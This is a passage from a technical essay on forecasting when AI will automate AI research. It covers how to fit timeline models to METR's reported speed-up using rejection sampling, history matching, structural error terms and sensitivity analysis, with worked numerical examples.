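4. After many repetitions, the arrival dates in the surviving runs form the new forecast.

Parameter values that often produce the observed speed-up survive often, and values that rarely produce it mostly disappear. The survivors therefore follow the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the posterior. If the measurement is noisy, the modeller should not insist on an exact match. With normal noise, the computer can keep each run with probability

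exp(−miss² ÷ (2 × noise variance))

where the miss is the difference between the observation and the run's output. A run that misses by one standard deviation of the noise then has a 61% chance of survival, and one that misses by two has a 14% chance.

The procedure gives the right posterior if the equations are right, but it produces a tidy distribution of dates even if they are wrong, because it rescales the surviving runs to a total probability of one however few there are. In 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have reached a 1.7-fold speed-up. If the actual speed-up came from something the equations omit, all of those runs reached 1.7 for a different reason.

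Kwa's simpler model shows how filtering runs can give strange results. In its software equation, letting AI do a share f of research tasks multiplies research output by (1 ÷ (1 − f))^α. With α at 0.2, a multiplier of 1.7 requires f to be 93%. Even with α at 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, f has to be 78%, whereas Kwa put it between 25 and 50% in January 2026. A filter would therefore keep runs with unusually high f, unusually high α, or both. But the help might come from AI's skill at choosing experiments, which the model does not represent separately. The surviving values of f and α would then compensate for the missing skill, and the high f would make the model's milestone, 99% automation, seem closer than it is.

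The AI Futures Model does represent that skill as research taste, and the filter affected it. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median researcher. Lifland and colleagues give this as one reason the filtered model's date is earlier than a simpler extrapolation's. The value could be correct, since a recent system matched human experts at research taste in preliminary results from August. But the filter would have selected for high taste whether the extra speed came from better choices of experiment or from something outside the model. Research taste also largely determines when SAR arrives, so an error in it would directly shift the date.

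When the authors added a second observation, requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast dates became later. Many of the runs that fitted November had accelerated too sharply, reaching 1.7 from a May level below the authors' estimate. One data point can fix the height of a curve but barely constrain its slope, and the date of SAR depends heavily on the slope.

The authors compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

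| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November speed-up only | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the automation of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's effect on their work, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

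The two dates for research taste differ in whether they include parameter uncertainty. That method assumes that further automation will not speed up progress, whereas the full model includes this feedback. The assumption matters a great deal because, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

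### Where the August model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameter values and the equations. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first of their leading possible explanations concerned coding by AI systems near the Automated Coder level.

The cause may also be how the model treats the period before full automation. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, partly by assuming smaller research speed-ups in that period. If METR's estimate is right, this revision probably went too far. A structural error term set at the time could reasonably have been widest for that period, because the group had just revised that part of the model and had little data to check the new version.

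### Dividing the surprise

An invented example shows how a structural term changes the update. Speed-ups multiply, so it is easiest to work in natural logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding. Suppose a model predicts a 1.2-fold speed-up, and parameter uncertainty gives the logarithm a standard deviation of 0.2. An evaluator then reports 1.7. The miss is

ln(1.7) − ln(1.2) = 0.35

The noise in the report has a standard deviation of 0.25. (METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies about the same figure if it covers 90% of the probability.) With normal distributions centred on zero, each source of error takes a share of the miss equal to its variance divided by the total variance. Without a structural term, the parameters take

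0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.25²) = 39%

and noise takes the rest. If the modeller had already included an independent structural error with a scale of 0.3, the parameters take

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.25² + 0.3²) = 21%

| | No structural term | Structural term of scale 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken by the parameters | 39% | 21% |
| Share taken by the structural error | None | 47% |
| Share taken by noise | 61% | 32% |
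| Speed-up implied by the revised parameters | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Best estimate of the actual speed-up now | 1.37 | 1.52 |

The modeller with the structural term changes the parameters less but ends up with a higher estimate of the present speed-up. Because the model now allows for errors in its structure as well as its parameters, a large miss is less likely to be noise. A filter that kept only runs at exactly 1.7 would attribute the whole miss to the parameters, pushing their combined effect 1.7 standard deviations above its average.

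The modeller's forecast for next year should depend on whether the structural error lasts. If it does, the forecast should start from a speed-up of 1.52. If the error comes from a temporary advantage that is about to end, it should start from 1.29, which is lower than the starting point for a modeller with no structural error term. The modeller cannot tell from the observation which is right, because measurements of growth could not separate a lasting rate from a temporary excess.

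Rejection sampling can include a structural error term. Each run draws an error along with its parameter values, and the computer applies the same test to their combined output. Some runs pass because their parameters are high and others because their error is high, and each passing run keeps its error in the forecast. Also adjusting the resulting dates by hand for the same report would count the evidence twice.

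The example also shows that how surprising a result is depends on the structural error term. Before the report, the version without the term gave a 4% probability to a true speed-up of 1.7 or more, much as Kokotajlo's August simulations did. The version with the term would have given 17%. Once noise is included, however, a reported 1.7 is almost equally probable under both versions, and is 1.04 times as probable without the term as with it. A single noisy report is therefore poor evidence about the scale of structural error, even when it is important evidence about dates.

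### History matching

Rejection sampling never raises an alarm when hardly any runs fit. History matching can. *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes it as a popular and more hands-on alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. The modeller does not look for the most probable parameter values, but instead discards those that are too far from the data to be believable. Each set of values gets an implausibility score:

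implausibility = |observation − model output| ÷ √(model variance + structural variance + noise variance)

The model variance here is uncertainty about what the model would output for those parameter values. It arises when a simulation is so slow that modellers run it for only some values and estimate its output for the rest. It is zero for a model as quick as Kwa's. The usual cut-off is a score of 3, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of its average.

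With several observations, the modeller can score each set of values on all of them and use the worst score. In the AI Futures Project's case, a run would have to come acceptably close to both the 1.2-fold speed-up in May and the 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The modeller then discards the sets that fail, explores the remaining values in more detail, rescores them and repeats. If no values remain, either the structural variance understates the error in the equations or the noise estimate is too low.

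In the invented example, take parameter values for which the model's output is 1.2. With noise of 0.25 and no structural term, they score 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 1.4, so the modeller keeps them. The report is too imprecise to rule out even an average run. Now suppose an evaluator with better access had reported 1.7 with noise of only 0.05. The score becomes 7, and the modeller discards the values. The remaining values all give a speed-up between 1.46 and 1.98, a range that had about 15% of the prior probability.

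Adding the structural term of scale 0.3 brings the score back down to 1.1, so the average run is not ruled out. This term matters more when the measurement is more precise, because there is less noise to obscure the difference between a wrong parameter and a wrong equation. A large enough structural variance would keep any model from being ruled out, so the modeller again has to set the variance before seeing the observation.

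History matching does not assign probabilities to the remaining parameter values, so it does not give a distribution of dates by itself. A timeline modeller could use it as a check before filtering. If very few parameter values pass without a structural term and many pass with one, the filtered dates depend on trusting equations that fit the evidence only for unusual parameter values.

### Other explanations of the speed-up

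The division above treated 1.7 as a noisy measurement of AI's contribution. Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up and dispute the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause but not compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute as they become more productive. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies 1.24 times as much overall progress, even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli expected the two causes to be about equally important. If they contributed equally to a doubling, each would account for a factor of √2, or 1.41. In the invented example, attributing only that factor to AI would cut the miss from 0.35 to 0.16.

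Tadepalli also doubted the high estimates of AI's help. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff had put it as high as 12-fold. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI systems. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted those answers into an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. That figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli thought the true effect was somewhat higher.

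The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI research assistants, which were not good enough in 2024 to cause it. Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same improvement in training methods, a year later. If so, the speed-up is real but will not cause further acceleration, and a model that attributes it to automation will wrongly forecast that it will.

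Each explanation corresponds to a different part of a timeline model. Extra experiment compute would mean that an input was wrong, and a late improvement in training would mean that the equations mistimed a gain in algorithmic progress. Only the automation explanation justifies the filter that the AI Futures Project applied. The project could have given each explanation some probability, filtered on the speed-up that each one attributes to AI, and combined the results.

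Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the revision was in the right direction but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also suspected that many people were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. A forecaster who is catching up in this way has more to learn from the old evidence than from the METR report, and should not attribute the whole revision to the report.

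### Faster progress in pretraining

Later in November, OpenAI released data that seem at first to support the automation reading. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a system learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the system predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

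The usual scaling laws suggest that the curve should flatten instead. In a common form,

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is effective compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and a are constants. If C grows by g OOM a year, the loss falls at a yearly rate of

2.3 × a × g × (loss − E)

As the loss approaches the floor, the last factor shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute reduces the loss more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, g must therefore have risen more than sevenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing by 1.1 OOM a year, it would now have to grow by almost 8 OOM a year. If it had been growing by only 0.2 OOM a year, it would now have to grow by about 1.5.

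The second version has some support. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) noted that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems and then caught up using computing power it already had. gw considered this the default explanation but did not claim it was definitely true.

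A timeline model needs a different error term depending on whether the surprise is a catch-up or a lasting change. A catch-up raises effective compute once, whereas a lasting change multiplies its growth and so matters more the further away the milestone is.

Loss is also only part of the evidence about capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches systems to write code and solve scientific problems. A modeller who converts the fall in loss directly into progress towards an Automated Coder assumes that reinforcement learning adds as much as it used to.

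### Bottlenecks and the sign of the error

Both results from November showed faster progress than the standard models implied. A forecaster whose structural term covered only bottlenecks would have missed them by more than one with no term. In the invented example, if the error of scale 0.3 can only slow progress, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more falls from 4% to 0.8%. The term doesn't help after the report either, because its most probable value is zero. The parameters again absorb 39% of the miss, as they would if the modeller had left the term out.

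Other recent forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd compared people's judgements rather than equations, but hand adjustments such as Lifland's allowance for data bottlenecks are also judgements, and several of them added delay.

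A model revised after such a surprise should still allow for slowdowns. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), by the creator of the 2023 compute-centric model, traces the feedback loop in three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research progress, and more progress produces more capable AI. Davidson thought the METR report was strong evidence about the first stage. On the second, a doubling of speed from extra labour ruled out the view that a shortage of compute already holds progress back severely, but not that a shortage could start to limit progress later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. Algorithms that work only at larger scales could also slow progress if companies cannot keep expanding their training runs.

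Davidson's argument about the second stage holds only if the extra speed came from labour. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew unusually fast, Anthropic's progress does not show that labour can substitute for compute, and even the strong version of the bottleneck view could still be true. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is much more useful for forecasting a milestone in 2027 than one in 2032.

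Bottlenecks may also lie beyond the tasks that METR measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so allowing for a constant ratio in the requirement would not be enough. Tadepalli similarly argued that, even after SAR, automating AI research does not show that AI can master other fields, which may first require slow data collection in the outside world.

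A later bottleneck can easily cancel an early speed-up. Suppose progress in the base case runs at 1.7 times its normal rate for one year. If that pace lasted, the milestone would arrive after 1.6 years instead of 2.7. If progress instead fell to half its normal rate after the first year, the milestone would arrive after 3.1 years, later than in the original forecast. A forecaster who expects both effects can set the growth multiplier above 1 at the start and assign a separate probability to a later fall, with an uncertain date. Evidence such as METR's would then raise the early multiplier without automatically removing the risk of a later fall.

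## Testing how much the forecast depends on the term

Neither judgement nor data can determine the size of the structural error, so a modeller should include a sensitivity analysis, which shows readers how the forecast changes when the term changes. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* gives several purposes for such an analysis, including finding where new data would reduce uncertainty most and showing how much a decision depends on assumptions. These purposes require different tests. The tests below use the base case, with its parameter uncertainty of 0.8 OOM, and the numbers are again illustrative.

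### Varying the scale alone

The simplest test changes σ and keeps everything else fixed. The modeller should report several probabilities for each σ, because they respond differently. With a symmetric error in the requirement, and after discarding arrivals in the past, the results are:

| σ (OOM) | Arrival within one year | Arrival within three years | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 65% | Below 0.01% |
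| 0.5 | 2% | 62% | Below 0.01% |
| 1 | 6% | 59% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 2% |

In the first two columns, widening the distribution makes arrival within one year more likely but arrival within three years less likely. The median is about 2.7 years, and a wider distribution moves probability away from it in both directions, so more falls before one year and after three. Whether structural uncertainty makes early arrival less likely therefore depends on the deadline.

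The last column hardly changes until σ is well above 1. A modeller who tried only 0.5 and 1 would conclude that nobody needs to plan for a wait of more than ten years. The test should therefore include values of σ up to the largest a reasonable critic might defend.

### Dividing the variance

A modeller can also calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from the term. Because the variances add, the structural share of the uncertainty in the gap is

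structural share = σ² ÷ (0.8² + σ²)

This gives a share of 28% when σ is 0.5, 61% when it is 1 and 86% when it is 2. A modeller who wants a narrower forecast should focus more on the equations, and less on the parameters, as the share grows.

The formula works for the gap, which is a simple sum, but not for the arrival date, because growth slows after three years. Sobol indices extend the idea to models of any form. *Sensitivity Analysis*, the documentation of a model of food systems, describes the first-order index as the share of the output's variance that comes from one input acting alone. The total index also includes that input's interactions with the others.

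A modeller can estimate both indices by running the simulation in pairs:

- For the first-order index, the two runs in each pair share a structural error and draw all their parameters separately. The correlation between their arrival dates, over many pairs, is the index.
- For the total index, the two runs share all their parameters and draw separate structural errors. The index is one minus the correlation.

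In the base case with σ at 1, the structural error alone accounts for 60% of the variance in the arrival date and the parameters alone for 38%. The other 2% comes from their interaction, because an extra OOM of structural error delays arrival more if the parameters have already pushed the milestone past the slowdown.

Interactions are larger when the error multiplies another quantity. If growth is constant, the arrival time is the gap times the number of years per OOM. If structural error gives the years per OOM a standard deviation equal to half the mean, the error alone accounts for 74% of the variance in arrival time, the gap for 21% and their interaction for 5%.

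If a model has several structural terms, the modeller can compute one sensitivity index for the whole group. Grouping also helps after calibration, because fitting a model to data often makes a parameter and an error term depend on each other, and the usual indices assume independent inputs. The modeller can put the dependent quantities in one group, but that group's index doesn't separate the effect of the structural error from the effect of the parameters.

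The error term's share of the variance depends on the modeller's choice of σ, so a share of 61% is not evidence that the equations are bad. The share can't be calculated for an error with a Cauchy distribution, which has no defined variance, so modellers who use very heavy-tailed distributions should compare percentiles instead.

### Finding the tipping points

The tests so far start from a value of σ and calculate the forecast. A modeller can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose an organisation will prepare for a long wait only if the chance of waiting more than five years is at least 10%. In the base case, five years of growth closes 4.5 OOM, which is 1.5 OOM above the average gap. The chance reaches 10% when 1.5 OOM is 1.28 standard deviations, so the total standard deviation has to be 1.17 OOM. Then

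σ = √(1.17² − 0.8²) = 0.85 OOM

The organisation now needs to judge only whether σ is above or below 0.85, which is easier than estimating its exact value but may still be hard. The two forecasters whose answers illustrated how to elicit σ would advise the organisation differently, because one gave an 8% chance of waiting more than five years and the other gave 17%.

If the error is symmetric and the modeller keeps arrivals dated in the past, the chance of waiting more than five years never passes 50%, however large σ is, because five years is later than the median and raising σ does not move the median. This limit follows from the assumption of symmetry, so it does not show that the forecast is robust. If the modeller discards past arrivals, the chance passes 50% once σ is about 4.5 OOM, which means the requirement could easily be wrong by a factor of 30,000. If the error can only cause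 delay, the chance reaches 10% at a σ of 0.5 OOM and 50% at 2.1 OOM.

### Changing the placement, sign and tail

Tipping points depend on the form of the error term, so the modeller should vary the form too. The next table compares a symmetric error in the requirement with four alternatives. The growth multiplier has a median of 1 and usually falls between 0.75 and 1.33. The delay has a 30% chance of occurring and lasts two years. All five versions include the parameter uncertainty and exclude past arrivals.

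| Version of the term | Median (years) | Within one year | More than five years | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, normal, σ = 1 | 2.7 | 6% | 12% | 0.02% |
| Requirement, bottlenecks only, σ = 1 | 3.8 | 0.2% | 23% | 0.04% |
| Requirement, Student t with three degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 2.8 | 7% | 16% | 1% |
| Growth multiplier | 2.7 | 2% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Possible delay | 3.2 | 0.6% | 13% | Below 0.01% |

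The chance of waiting more than five years is 12% or 13% whether the omission changes the requirement, changes the growth rate or causes a delay. These figures are close partly because of the scales in the example, where a 25% slowdown adds as much time as one extra OOM. But the chance of arrival within a year differs by a factor of ten across the same three versions. Where the error is therefore matters to someone deciding whether to finish a safety measure this year, but matters little for planning for the early 2030s.

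The sign matters most for the median and the five-year figure, and the tail for the ten-year figure, which rises about fiftyfold when the t distribution replaces the normal. A modeller who has time to test only a few alternatives should choose them based on the dates readers care about.

### Strengthening and weakening the prior

After fitting the term to data, a modeller can test whether the result still depends on the prior. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior density to a power slightly above 1 to strengthen the prior, or slightly below 1 to weaken it. Raising a normal prior to a power divides its standard deviation by the square root of that power, so a power of 2 changes a σ of 1 OOM to 0.71, and a power of 0.5 changes it to 1.41.

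The modeller doesn't have to refit the model. Each saved run already includes a structural error, so the modeller weights the run by the prior density of that error raised to α − 1, where α is the power applied to the prior. With α = 2, a run whose error is one σ from zero counts 61% as much as a run with no error, and one at two σ counts 14% as much. The weighted runs give the new forecast. The method also includes a check for weights that make the estimates unreliable.

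The modeller then raises the likelihood to different powers too, which approximates having more or less data. Kallioinen and colleagues measure how far each change moves the posterior and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a standard normal distribution, a sensitivity of 0.05 means that the mean shifts by roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the power changes by a factor of two.

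Changing the prior and the likelihood separately helps to identify why the posterior is sensitive. If it responds to both changes, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak. Their example of weak data resembles the position of timeline modellers. A researcher believes that an event occurs in about one case in 1,000, observes 100 cases and finds none. The estimate still depends heavily on the prior, because almost any low rate would produce no events in 100 cases.

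Their example of conflict comes from predicting body fat from 13 measurements such as height, weight and wrist size. They gave all 13 coefficients the same prior, and the fitted values looked reasonable. The test flagged only the wrist coefficient. Wrist sizes vary much less than the other measurements, so their coefficient had to be larger, and the common prior pulled it towards zero. After they scaled each prior to its measurement, the coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86. A timeline modeller could make the same mistake by using one default scale for errors measured in OOM, doublings and years.

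In the base case with σ at 1, doubling the power of the prior lowers the chance of waiting more than five years from 12% to 8%, and halving it raises the chance to 18%. Scaling the likelihood does not change the chance, because measurements of existing systems have almost no influence on an error 3 OOM away. They do affect the estimate for the newest existing system, whose estimated surplus was 0.43 OOM in the earlier example. A stronger prior reduces that surplus to 0.38 OOM and a weaker one raises it to 0.46 OOM, while strengthening or weakening the likelihood has the opposite effects.

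Power-scaling cannot shift a distribution without also changing its width or shape, so it will not reveal that a normal error centred on zero should have been centred on a delay. If σ has its own prior, the modeller should scale only that top-level prior, since scaling the error's distribution as well would affect the error twice. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop. They recommend changing a prior that is informative by accident, but one chosen deliberately from prior knowledge may be worth keeping. The modeller should expect a warning for a timeline and report it.

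### Tests of published models

Published timeline models come with sensitivity analyses, but many of these change only the inputs. A test changes only the inputs if setting the original model's parameters to different values would produce the altered model. Otherwise, it changes the model's structure.

Kwa's test for METR varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others from their ranges. Two parameters had large effects on the median date of 99% automation: β, which sets how much harder software gains become, and 1/v, which sets how slowly effective compute turns into automation. But a β of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034, and 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to move it to 2036. The relative importance of labour and compute made surprisingly little difference, because automation expands labour while companies expand compute, so research speeds up either way. Like a first-order index, the test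 shows the effect of each parameter by itself, and it is less suited to finding the effects of combinations, such as a high β together with slow automation.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's 2023 model, includes a parameter importance analysis that Epoch AI calls superficial. The site also repeats the main 10,000-run simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the training requirement. Neither analysis changes the model's equations.

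The AI Futures Project's basic sensitivity analysis also varies parameters. The forecast date for the Automated Coder depends most on how sharply time horizon growth accelerates, how fast horizons double now, and what horizon an Automated Coder needs. The speed of the later takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

The first of these parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, so its value determines whether the trend is exponential or accelerating. Kwa reported that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Because the modellers had made the shape of the trend, a structural question, into an input, anyone could see how much the forecast depended on it.

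Kwa responded by building a model without time horizons, arguing that they are too poorly defined to settle the parameter and that estimates of uplift could give much tighter ranges. Kwa may be right, but removing a sensitive parameter narrows a forecast even when nobody has learned anything. Unless the replacement evidence is better, the uncertainty should move into the structural term. Kwa also concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification, since a model with a quarter of the parameters gave a similar date. This does test the model's structure, but only weakly, because Kwa changed many assumptions at once, not all in the same direction, and took the parameter values partly from existing timeline models.

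When a test changes a model's structure rather than its inputs, the old parameter values may not suit the new equations. When Kokotajlo switched the time horizon trend from accelerating to exponential, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2030 instead if the doubling time is about four months, a faster rate that seems to fit recent progress. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should stay the same, particularly the horizon an Automated Coder needs, because an exponential trend implies a different view of what horizons mean. The five-year shift therefore reflects both the new curve and the use of parameters chosen for the old one.

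Whitfill, Snodin and Becker dealt with this by refitting the model. Their main forecast keeps the return to compute constant. In Appendix F, they let it fall as compute grows, estimate how quickly it falls from the same language models, and re-estimate the effect of experiments so that the whole model still matches past progress. The new curve fits slightly better, with compute explaining 97.2% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, up from 94.9%. But it lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Changing only the inputs to the first curve would not have shown how much the forecasts differ between two curves that fit the past almost equally well.

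They also tested the assumption that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, and their algebra gives the exact error that results if it is false. Written with x for the ratio λ/β, the error in the growth of effective compute is

(experiment share − x × training share) × (growth of training compute − growth of experiment compute)

The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for x. Suppose experiments use 90% of compute, training uses 10%, and training compute grows by 0.1 OOM a year less than experiment compute. The error term is then (0.9 − 0.095) × (−0.1), or about −0.08 OOM a year. If total compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year, effective compute would grow by 0.98 OOM a year without this term, so omitting it overstates growth by about 9%.

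Lifland and colleagues used a weighted mixture of their three methods for setting the requirement, so their overall forecast accounts for disagreement between the methods but not for errors in the equations all three share.

If nobody has written an alternative equation, the modeller can disturb the existing one. Dent and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the quantities that a simulation carries from step to step, or letting its fixed parameters vary over time. In Kwa's model, that could mean adding a small shock to software efficiency every month, or letting β drift from year to year. Dent and colleagues recommend running many such experiments at selected parameter values to measure the variance of each output and the correlations between outputs. The correlations would show whether a disturbance that delays one milestone also delays the next. These experiments can't reveal the effect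 of something the model lacks, such as a stock of training data.

### Choosing which part to improve first

A part of the model that contributes a large share of the variance is worth improving only if a better forecast could change what someone does. Strong and Oakley therefore measure structural errors by their effect on decisions. They calculate the expected value of learning the errors exactly, and loosely interpret it as an upper bound on the "expected value of model improvement". Real improvements will usually be worth less, because a better sub-model still has some error.

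The value of the information is the difference between two expected results: the result if the decision-maker learns the error before choosing, and the result if they choose now using the average over all possible errors.

Suppose, for example, that a foundation is considering a five-year project. The project gains $9 million if the milestone takes more than five years and loses $1 million otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a long wait is above 10%. With σ at 1, the chance is 12% and the expected gain is

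0.12 × $10 million − $1 million = $0.2 million

If the foundation could learn the structural error first, it would cancel the project in about 68% of cases and avoid most of the losses. The expected gain would rise to $0.75 million, so the information is worth about $0.54 million. Learning the parameters exactly would be worth $0.40 million.

The same method can rank the parts of the model. Suppose the structural error is the sum of independent errors in the three links between research inputs and automation:

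| Link | Standard deviation of its error (OOM) | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Research inputs to algorithmic progress | 0.3 | $0.09 million |
| Effective compute to capability | 0.5 | $0.21 million |
| Capability to automation | 0.81 | $0.40 million |

The three values add up to more than $0.54 million because they overlap. Learning one error can be enough to settle the decision. On these figures the modeller should start with the last link, but the figures are upper bounds, and that link is the hardest to study before the milestone arrives. If a year of work could remove most of the error in the second link and almost none in the last, the modeller should start with the second.

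The ranking also depends on the stakes. If the project could gain only $1 million instead of $9 million, the foundation would need a 50% chance of a long wait to justify it, far above the current 12%. Learning the entire structural error would then be worth only about $20,000, because it would rarely change the decision. The variance shares would be the same in both cases.

### What a forecast should report

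Some forecasters already report part of what readers need. The AI Futures Project publishes the model's output separately from each forecaster's adjusted dates, with reasons for the main adjustments. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates in April 2026, it also listed the causes, so readers could tell that the shift had come from inputs. What is missing is a statement of how large the modellers think the remaining structural error is, and where it enters. For the base case with σ at 1, such a statement could read as follows:

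| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Placement and unit | Error in the requirement, in OOM |
| Shape | Normal, centred on zero, with past arrivals discarded |
| Scale and its source | 1 OOM, judged from revisions to earlier models |
| Omissions it covers | Work that benchmarks leave out, and undiscovered mistakes |
| Omissions it does not cover | The compute slowdown, which is already in the growth schedule |
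| Influence of data | None at the milestone; the scale is the prior |
| Chance of arrival within one year | 0.9% without the term, 6% with it |
| Chance of more than five years | 3% without the term, 12% with it |
| Share of the gap's variance | 61% |
| Tipping point | The chance of more than five years reaches 10% at σ = 0.85 |

The modeller should date the statement and keep old versions, so that readers can check whether the term's scale, σ, was set before the evidence that tests it appeared. When the forecast is revised, the modeller should report separately how much of the change came from new inputs, new equations and a new σ. A forecaster with room for only one line should give the early and late probabilities with and without the term, because the median is 2.7 years either way.
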